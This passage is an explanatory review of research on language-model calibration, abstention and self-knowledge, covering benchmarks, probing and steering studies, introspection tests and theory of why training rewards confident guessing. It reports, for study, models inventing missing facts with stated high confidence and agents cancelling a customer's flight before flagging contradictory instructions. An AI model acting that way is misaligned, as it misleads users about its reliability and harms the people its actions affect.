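Selective refusal could still rest on a simple learned cue, such as declining whenever a name looks obscure. A good cue to one's own ignorance is useful whether or not we call it self-knowledge, but it may fail on unfamiliar kinds of question. Artificial Analysis has published a tenth of the original questions for developers to use, and models could have learned the test from these. There is little sign that they did, since net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models. This comparison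 would not reveal training on other questions of the same style.

### Questions that nobody can answer

Unlike AA-Omniscience, which uses questions that have answers, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond to questions with no definite answer as posed. In one example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, some of them made by deleting information needed to solve a maths or science problem. The study tested 20 models, mostly from 2024. A model could pass by saying that it didn't know, expressing uncertainty or pointing out what was missing.

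Models abstained on anywhere from nearly all the unanswerable questions in one dataset to nearly none in a set of medical cases. Model size made almost no difference within the Llama family, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Training for reasoning made two models abstain 24% less on average than the ordinary chat models they were built from, even on maths and science. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. They expressed more doubt in their written reasoning than in their final answers, and still ended with a definite answer.

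Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's question) describing when to abstain made both chat and reasoning models abstain more often, without a significant loss of precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. A model that couldn't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones would have started refusing both just as readily. Part of the failure to abstain therefore lies in the models' default policy of answering, which suggests a milder conclusion than the paper's own, that models have a "fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty". *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also supports the milder conclusion, finding that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline the unsolvable ones.

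These questions also measure something narrower than self-knowledge. A model has to read the question carefully to notice that the dog's weight is missing, but it needs no information about the limits of its own memory. A model could do well on these questions and badly on AA-Omniscience, or the reverse.

Later work has mostly confirmed the effect of reasoning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared chat and reasoning versions of models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The chat versions were better at abstaining than at answering, a result driven by four of the six pairs, while the reasoning versions tended to do worse at abstaining. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave GPT 5.4 and its smaller variants 6,069 instructions for a robot, each with an image. The large and small variants abstained at similar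 rates, and higher reasoning effort made them abstain less.

GPT-6 Astra is an exception to this poor record. *CausalDS* (2026) tests whether data-science agents can draw causal conclusions and recognise when the data do not support one. In one tier of the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra passed every type of abstention question on both a realistic and a hard exam. No other model did so, and the lowest pass rate on the realistic exam was 20.5%. Nearly all the models passed the tier's answerable questions, so they differed mainly in abstention. The skill can also be narrow. On the realistic exam, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 86.7% of the abstention questions about identification (whether the data can determine an effect at all), but only 11.1% of those about estimating an effect or diagnosing bias.

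### Confidence in a diagnosis

In medicine, a wrong answer can do much more harm than a refusal. In RadLE 2.0, a test by the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, models diagnose 200 radiology cases and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a high-confidence answer earns full points if it is right and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero.

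A panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000. The best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The gap reflects differences in both diagnostic skill and judgement about confidence. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of any model, close to that of the radiologists, but had a lower main score than Claude Fable 5. Open-weight models (whose developers release the trained parameters) and specialised medical models attempted nearly every case and were often confidently wrong. According to the lab, several models would have scored much better by declining to answer more often.

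The radiologists scored only about half the maximum, which suggests that the cases are difficult. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the test as deliberately skewed towards complex cases. On that version, Gemini 3.0 Pro got 51% right, trainees 45% and qualified radiologists 83%. The results are a poor guide to how models handle routine scans.

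### How errors compound over a long task

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files or booking travel, and reading the results. A small error in its confidence at each step can become a large one over the whole task. Suppose a task has 30 steps, the agent has a 97% chance of getting each one right, and it believes the chance is 99%. If a single mistake ruins the task and the steps are independent,

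true chance of success = 0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40

believed chance of success = 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

An error of two percentage points per step has grown to 34 points.

Real tasks are less tidy. An agent can notice a mistake and repair it, and several different actions may be acceptable at the same point. For this reason *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rejects the idea of scoring confidence in individual steps. It defines the right confidence at step t as

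cₜ ≈ P(the whole task succeeds | everything the agent has seen and done up to step t)

The paper warns against pooling these confidences across tasks and steps into one score, because the effects of task difficulty and step depth can be mistaken for an ability to predict the outcome. For instance, if failed attempts usually run longer, an agent whose confidence simply fell with every step would appear to predict failure.

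In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured confidence in whole tasks. They had three models attempt 100 programming tasks that each required substantial changes to existing software. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before, during or after the attempt. The second copy could read the files but couldn't run tests.

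| Model | Actual success | Mean confidence after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were heavily overconfident, and their estimates barely separated successes from failures. The separation seems to have been slightly worse when the models saw the finished work. All three models showed this decline, but with 100 tasks it wasn't statistically significant for any one of them. One possible explanation is that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewing model's confidence and draws its attention away from how hard the task was.

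Confidence usually fell as the work progressed, in both successful and failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, below its actual success rate. The drop was slightly larger in attempts that succeeded.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered confidence by about the same amount on good and bad solutions, so it did not help tell them apart. For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidence fell more on bad solutions, as it should, but the differences were not statistically significant.

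The study does not show how well an agent would judge its work if it could run tests, as programmers normally do. Its agents also only gave estimates and could not choose to stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair differ only in one detail that makes it wrong to proceed with one of them, such as a missing tool or two records that contradict each other. To pass the pair, an agent must complete the task that can be done and either decline the other or ask for clarification.

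An agent cannot score well on this design just by refusing often. One that always refuses fails every pair, as does one that always acts, and one that refuses at random can pass at most 25%. The 17 models passed 45.7% on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro (59.5%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%) did best, so these agents recognise many of the situations in which they should stop. They are still much better at acting, averaging 80.6% on tasks they should complete and 59.1% on tasks they should decline. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that scored higher on declining than on acting. A model that completed the normal version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to decline the altered one.

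In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures to abstain came after a tool's output had shown the agent the problem. In one task, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

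## Do models hold uncertainty information that they fail to report?

A model may give a poor confidence number because it lacks information about its likely errors or because it fails to report the information it has. Better reporting can help only in the second case.

### Asking a model whether it knows

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes two early tests, run at Anthropic on models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the first, the researchers asked a model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true", called P(True), as its confidence.

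Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers with P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than the average answer. Showing the model five of its own answers to the question before asking it to judge one also helped, though less for long answers such as computer programs. Answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge than answers from larger ones.

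In the second test, the researchers trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each training question, so if 20 were right, the target was 20/30 ≈ 0.67. The table shows how well the 52-billion-parameter model separated the questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on the first four tasks |
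|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia taught the model something that carried over unevenly to other tasks. Calibration carried over less well, and the model was mostly underconfident on those tasks.

P(IK) shows what a model can learn to predict about itself, which is more than it would report without that training. But Kadavath and colleagues noted that the model might have learned how hard a question is for anyone, rather than whether it knows the answer. To check, they compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different data. Each predicted its own success slightly better than the other's.

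### Looking inside the model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers, often several thousand, called its activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to these numbers:

estimated accuracy = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

Here h₁ to h_d are the activations, and the researchers choose b and the weights w using one set of questions. If the formula then predicts accuracy on new questions, the activations contain information about accuracy.

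A probe can't show whether the model uses that information to generate its output. To find out, researchers have to change the activations. In activation patching, they run the model on two slightly different prompts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. In steering, they add a chosen list of numbers to the activations to change the output in a particular way.

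Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, applied probes and steering to Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question to find the model's success rate, then fitted a probe to predict that rate from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model started to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80. On test questions, the probe explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy, but under a third in a supplementary analysis that used compressed activations.

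A second probe predicted the confidence that the model would state. The researchers compared the weights u and v of the two probes by their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

which is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It stayed below 0.04 in every layer. That alone is weak evidence of separation, because two random directions among thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. A better test was to erase the ten directions most useful for predicting stated confidence. The accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explanatory power, so most of the information about accuracy lay elsewhere.

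The two signals conflicted when one prompt asked for both a confidence and a solution. The cosine similarity between high confidence and high accuracy reached 0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 with the joint prompt. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". The name is doubtful, because their joint prompt asked for the confidence first, and they took the activations before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem seems to have been enough to cause the conflict.

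They then used the accuracy probe to correct the stated confidence, steering the model on each question until it stated roughly the number the probe predicted. On a set of maths problems, this cut the ECE from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral, from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen. These figures compare averages over 50 runs per question, so they aren't comparable with errors measured on single answers. Because the corrected values came from the probe, a developer could get much the same result by printing the probe's estimate next to the answer.

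### Where the inflated number comes from

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They studied two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and repeated some of the work on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one and asked for the rating again. They selected the cases where this sharply reduced the model's preference for high ratings and traced which components were responsible.

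Cutting the 3,000 most important connections in each network, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. The most important components were largely the same across three sets of questions.

A control experiment on the smaller Qwen model helps explain why a correct answer would lower a model's confidence. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had answered "architect", but the correct answer was "politician". Across many such questions, substituting the correct answer lowered the preference for high ratings by 8.50 on the paper's scale. Substituting a plausible wrong answer, such as "priest", lowered it by 7.71, and substituting an unrelated phrase, such as "board game", lowered it by 8.68. These components therefore seem to raise confidence in whatever answer the model itself gave, whether or not it is true.

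Some of the components that influence stated confidence may still respond to whether an answer is correct. Zhao and colleagues had set aside the cases where the correct answer raised confidence. When they searched those cases separately, they found different components, none of which were in the original top ten.

Changing the ten most important components brought average confidence much closer to accuracy.

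| Model and questions | ECE before | Lowest ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, factual questions (PopQA) | 0.492 | 0.111 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, factual questions (PopQA) | 0.570 | 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 0.171 | 0.074 |

The paper reports no AUROC, so it doesn't show whether the changed confidences still separate right answers from wrong ones. On PopQA, the intervention that gave Llama its lowest ECE, 0.018, had a Brier score of 0.161, while a gentler intervention had a higher ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score of 0.146. The stronger intervention probably made the confidences less informative about individual answers. Platt scaling, a standard formula that adjusts confidences using past right and wrong answers, cut the ECE to 0.008 on the same task without changing the model's internals. The experiments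 are good evidence about where overconfidence arises in these small models, but weaker evidence that removing it reveals hidden knowledge of their errors.

### Do hedging words carry the information?

Models also express uncertainty with phrases such as "I think" or "it is likely". If a model consistently used "perhaps" for answers it was 80% sure of, the word would be useful despite its unusual meaning. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions.

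For each phrase, the two Yale researchers averaged the sampling agreement of the sentences that contained it. They counted a new answer as agreeing with a sentence if it didn't contradict it. They used this average to predict the agreement of other sentences with the same phrase. The typical error was 0.08 to 0.16 within one set of questions and 0.12 to 0.29 between sets. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A reader who learned how much agreement "likely" indicates in GPT-5's answers on one subject could therefore be badly misled on another.

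The phrases' averages also differed little. Within a set of questions, their standard deviation was typically 8% to 29% of the mean. With a mean of 0.70, for example, a standard deviation of 20% would be 0.14. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest prediction errors of any model, but its phrases were also among the least varied, so its low error is weak evidence that it chose its wording carefully.

Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order from one set of questions to another. For Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation was 0.88. But Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase, and when they left it out, the correlation fell to 0.27. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. In these models, whether the model hedges carries much more information than which hedge it uses. Even that information concerns the model's consistency rather than its accuracy, because a model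 that repeats the same mistake has high sampling agreement.

*SelfReflect* (Kirchhoff, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can summarise all the answers they might give and how likely each one is, for example "most likely Canberra, but possibly Sydney". The researchers scored each summary by comparing it with the answers the model gave when sampled repeatedly. In tests on 20 models, neither reasoning before answering nor fine-tuning produced faithful summaries. The models succeeded only when the researchers sampled several answers first and put them in the prompt.

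A model that has its earlier answers in the prompt can write the summary by reading and counting them, without any access to its internal state. Its success in this case shows that it can describe uncertainty in words, so its failure without the samples suggests that it can't work out the spread of its answers before writing them. This may also be why the Anthropic models judged an answer more accurately after seeing five of their own attempts.

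### Reading one's own state or judging the question

A teacher can often predict which exam questions a student will get wrong without access to the student's mind, because some questions are hard for everyone. A model could predict its own errors in the same way. If two models had equal overall scores, but one was strong on chess and weak on French rivers and the other was the reverse, an estimate of general difficulty would give both the same confidence on every question. A model with information about its own knowledge would predict its errors more accurately.

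In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) turn this idea into a test of privileged access. They argue that a report shows introspection only if it depends on internal states in ways that nobody could recover from the input alone. They re-examined studies in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers, given only the raw representations of the input words before the network had processed them, matched or beat the models. When Singh and colleagues made one set of labels independent of the text's meaning, the models did little better than always guessing the most common label.

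The same comparison would be a useful check on confidence probes. Miao and Ungar's probe works from the end of the prompt, before the model answers, so it may partly measure how difficult the question is in general.

Anthropic's experiments with Claude avoid this problem by changing the model's state directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control text. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected "thought". In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an unexpected pattern that seemed related to loudness or shouting. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. The model reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed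 the concept, so it can't have inferred this from its own output.

Singh and colleagues accept that this design involves privileged access but question what the models detect. They added a condition in which they left the model's activations unchanged and told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Claude's basic pattern, often reported these prompts as injections too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate choice, neither model could reliably distinguish manipulated text from injections. The models may be detecting only that something is unusual.

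This objection doesn't settle what happens in Claude, whose activations the researchers couldn't access. Lindsey himself stresses that failures are the norm and says he has not directly shown that the model represents its own state. The dispute over mechanism matters less for output uncertainty, because even a general sense that something is unusual would be a useful warning if it occurred when the model was about to make a mistake. But noticing an injected concept is a different task from detecting one's own errors, and a model that can do the first may not be able to do the second.

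### A test that uses decisions

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) studies confidence through a Delegate Game, in which a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate whose earlier results appear in the prompt. The goal is for the team to answer as many questions correctly as possible. A model that can tell what it doesn't know should pass to the teammate the questions it tends to get wrong.

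To separate this from judging difficulty, Ackerman used partial correlations. Let x be the decision to answer, y whether the model got the question right in an earlier test, and z how easy the question looks. The correlation that remains after accounting for z is

r(x, y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that decisions correlate at 0.40 with correctness, and that both correlate at 0.60 with how easy the question looks. The partial correlation between decisions and correctness is then (0.40 − 0.36) / 0.64 ≈ 0.06, so nearly all of the apparent self-knowledge came from judging how easy the question looked. Ackerman controlled for several cues, including topic, question length and, where the data allowed, human difficulty ratings or the model's own estimate of how many educated people would know the answer.

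Many of the models, which dated from 2024 and 2025, still showed a statistically significant effect, but the largest partial correlation with correctness was 0.3. The controls can't rule out every cue, so even this correlation may partly reflect judgements of difficulty. The models' decisions followed their token probabilities more closely, with partial correlations of up to nearly 0.5. Those probabilities predicted correctness only moderately well, with AUROCs between 0.5 and 0.75. The weak correlation between decisions and correctness is therefore partly due to the probabilities themselves rather than how the models use them.

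The cues about difficulty often predicted the models' decisions to delegate at least as well as the models' own uncertainty did. Some cues were misleading, and several models delegated a larger share of the questions with numerical answers even though they did better than average on those. Some models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, which looks like a habit of answering rather than a lack of information. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for its team to beat the better of its two members, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

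### Missing information or a poor report?

Models contain information about their likely errors, so "cannot" is false if it means that they have none. Probes predict accuracy in models that state their confidence poorly, and the models Ackerman tested used some information about their own uncertainty when deciding whether to delegate. "Cannot reliably report" is much better supported. Stated confidence, hedging phrases and summaries all leave out information that researchers can recover by other means, although the studies of model internals cover only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

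Miao and Ungar go further and call the problem "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". Their own results suggest that it is both. Suppose a model's success rate varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. A report that used everything in a probe explaining 55% of that variance would still have a typical error of

0.30 × √(1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.20

or 20 percentage points. Better reporting could remove much of the overconfidence, but it would still leave the user with a rough estimate of whether the model can answer a particular question.

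## Why does training produce confident errors?

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict each next token in a huge body of text. In post-training, developers turn the resulting base model into an assistant by showing it example answers and using reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts the network to make high-scoring ones more likely. Pretraining can explain why a model invents facts even if the training text contains no mistakes, but not why it reports 95% confidence in them.

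### What next-token training rewards

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p̂(x) over the training text, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to text x. Suppose a phrase continues with "tea" in 70% of its appearances and with "coffee" in the rest. If the model gives "tea" probability q, its average loss is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.7, where the loss is 0.61, compared with 0.93 at q = 0.95. Overconfidence increases the loss, so training pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text.

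These frequencies describe what people write, not what is true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence reporting that a certain woman had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Such sentences are common, so a good predictor of text must give them some probability, but nearly any new one it makes up will be false.

Base models can be calibrated on the meanings of their answers as well as on individual tokens. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that how often base models' sampled answers agreed in meaning was a well-calibrated measure of confidence on the four sets of questions it used. But a calibrated model can still be wrong nearly all the time. If it has no information about someone's birthday, the calibrated probability for each date is about 1/365. If it then writes "3 July", that answer looks the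 same to the reader as one with a probability of 0.99.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong. The answers sounded confident, but the differences between them showed that the model was uncertain.

### Why writing valid text is harder than recognising it

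Kalai and Vempala proved a lower bound on the rate of such errors for one class of facts. Kalai and colleagues derived a more general bound by comparing writing valid text with judging whether a given text is valid.

Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but false ones, with |V| and |E| members. The training data are drawn from a distribution p, which the proof assumes is free of errors. The model's error rate, err = p̂(E), is the probability that a text it writes belongs to E.

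Now imagine an exam made of texts to mark as valid or false. Half are drawn from p, so they are valid, and half are drawn uniformly from E. We use the model to take the exam by marking a text as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|. If err_iiv is the share of texts this rule misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. δ is the difference between how often the model writes these texts and how often they occur in the source.

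The proof adds up the rule's mistakes:

- If the rule accepts a false text, that text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the exam, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much.
- If the rule rejects valid texts, they must lie below the threshold. The model writes texts from below the threshold about as often as they occur in the source, give or take δ. Few of those it writes can be valid, because there are at most |V| valid texts and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest are errors.

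Suppose ten people's birthdays come up equally often in the source, but by chance the training data cover only eight of them. There are 10 true statements and 10 × 364 = 3,640 false ones, so the threshold is 1/3,640 ≈ 0.0002747. The model gives each of the eight true statements it has learned a probability of 0.1. For each of the other two people, it spreads 0.1 evenly over 365 dates, or about 0.0002740 per date, which is just below the threshold.

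The rule therefore rejects the two true statements it should have accepted. They make up a fifth of the valid half of the exam, so err_iiv = 0.1. The model writes statements above the threshold 80% of the time, exactly as often as they occur in the source, so δ = 0 and

err ≥ 2 × 0.1 − 10/3,640 − 0 ≈ 0.197

The model's error rate is 0.2 × 364/365 ≈ 0.199, so the bound is nearly exact here. But the bound is useless when there is one valid and one false answer, as on a true-or-false question, because |V|/|E| is then 1 and the bound falls to zero or below. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

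The bound matters only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it so. They consider multiplying the model's probabilities for all texts in T by a common factor, then rescaling all the probabilities to keep the total at 1. As the factor moves away from 1, the loss initially changes at a rate whose size is δ. If δ were large, this simple adjustment would lower the loss, and training should already have made it.

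### Facts that appear once

A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how many facts are missing from a training set, even though nobody can list them. If 20% of the birthday statements in the data concern people whose birthday appears only once, then removing one statement at random has a 20% chance of removing a person's birthday from the data entirely. The next birthday statement drawn from the same source should have about the same chance of being new.

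Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. With probability at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if the number varies between questions. For birthdays, it is 364.

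With 100 million training examples and a singleton rate of 0.20,

err ≥ 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ = 0.18 − δ

With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 0.90, so the bound is uninformative. The predicted errors are mainly about people whose birthdays the data never mention. The model may have memorised the birthdays it saw once, and the bound uses those birthdays only to estimate how much is missing from the data.

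This explains why models rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which appear many times in the training data. It doesn't explain the notorious problem of invented references to books and articles, because most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent references because a network stores facts less reliably than a database does. They also attribute letter-counting mistakes to a limitation of the model, which reads tokens rather than letters.

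### Abstaining escapes the bound

If we retrain the ten-person model to write "I don't know" about the two missing people, its error rate falls to zero. Texts above the threshold now make up 100% of its output but only 80% of the source, because the source contains no "I don't know" answers. So δ = 0.2, and the bound no longer requires any errors.

OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. As an extreme case, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that avoids them by answering a fixed list of questions from a database, doing arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise saying it doesn't know.

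The example also shows that δ differs from the calibration a user cares about. The abstaining model departs from its training text, yet every birthday it gives with high confidence is right. The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is easy to misread. The theorem applies to models that match the frequencies of their training text, and does not prevent a model from reporting accurate confidence in its answers.

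Another weak point in the original version is its definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala define a fact as something the source of documents can contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. This objection applies less to the later proof, which requires only that the source contain no false statements and allows V to include true statements that never occur in the source.

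### Why grading rewards guessing

Models can abstain but often don't. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is p, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever p is above zero, even at 1/365.

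Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t.

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, and should answer. With a 70% chance it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, and should decline. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.)

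*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reviewed ten influential tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than an answer with factual errors.

They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions.

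| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if errors cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

Accuracy ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When the prompt told it to make its best guess, it answered nearly every question and its overall accuracy rose to 21.8%. If its original answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra guesses were right, so it had mostly declined questions it couldn't answer.

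The grading argument explains why a model would guess, but not why it would state high confidence in the guess. A test that counts only right answers gives a guess the same score whether the model states 5% or 95% confidence in it.

### How post-training changes confidence

The best-known evidence that post-training damages calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On a multiple-choice exam, the base model's probabilities for options A to D closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala interpret this as a trade-off in which post-training reduces invented facts but worsens calibration. The comparison covers one model and its token probabilities, not the confidence it would state in words.

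Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, offer an explanation, which Wagner and Abend's coin illustrates. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the model answers "heads" with probability q, and a right answer earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest at q = 1. Training by likelihood on a record of past tosses would settle at q = 0.6. Reward training therefore tends to turn a slight preference into near-certainty.

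Qwen3-4B, a small model already trained with reinforcement learning, shows this sharpening. Xie and colleagues used a yes-or-no version of P(True) to measure its confidence in its own answers to trivia questions. Its confidence was at least 0.9 on about 69% of the questions and below 0.1 on 25%, with less than 6% in between. The model got only 54% right.

They then trained the model further with three methods on the same data, and measured averages over seven tasks. Supervised fine-tuning maximises the likelihood of example answers, GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, and DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

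| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning greatly improved calibration, at least on tasks like those in the training data. The results give weaker support to the other half of the paper's claim, that reward-based training makes confidence less reliable. GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged and slightly reduced the calibration error. DPO also reduced the calibration error, but it lowered AUROC. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower errors to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy in an overconfident model. That is plausible, but the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how much damage that training had done.

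*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) comes closer to testing the reward itself. It trained three small models with several rewards and found the most overconfidence when the reward counted only correctness, as right-or-wrong grading does. Rewards that also score confidence can reduce overconfidence.

Human preferences may also contribute to confident errors. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a second network, called a reward model, learns which answers people prefer and then scores the chatbot's answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes earlier findings that reward models often give confident responses higher scores, whether or not they are correct. Training with such a reward model could directly raise the chatbot's stated confidence, which training on an accuracy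 score would not do.

### Would different grading be enough?

Kalai and colleagues propose putting a test's penalties in the prompt, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. They tried this on SimpleQA with four models. They also added a check in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. The table gives average scores per question, where 1 is perfect. In the last two columns, a wrong answer loses 1 point.

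| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score with stated penalty | Score with stated penalty and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

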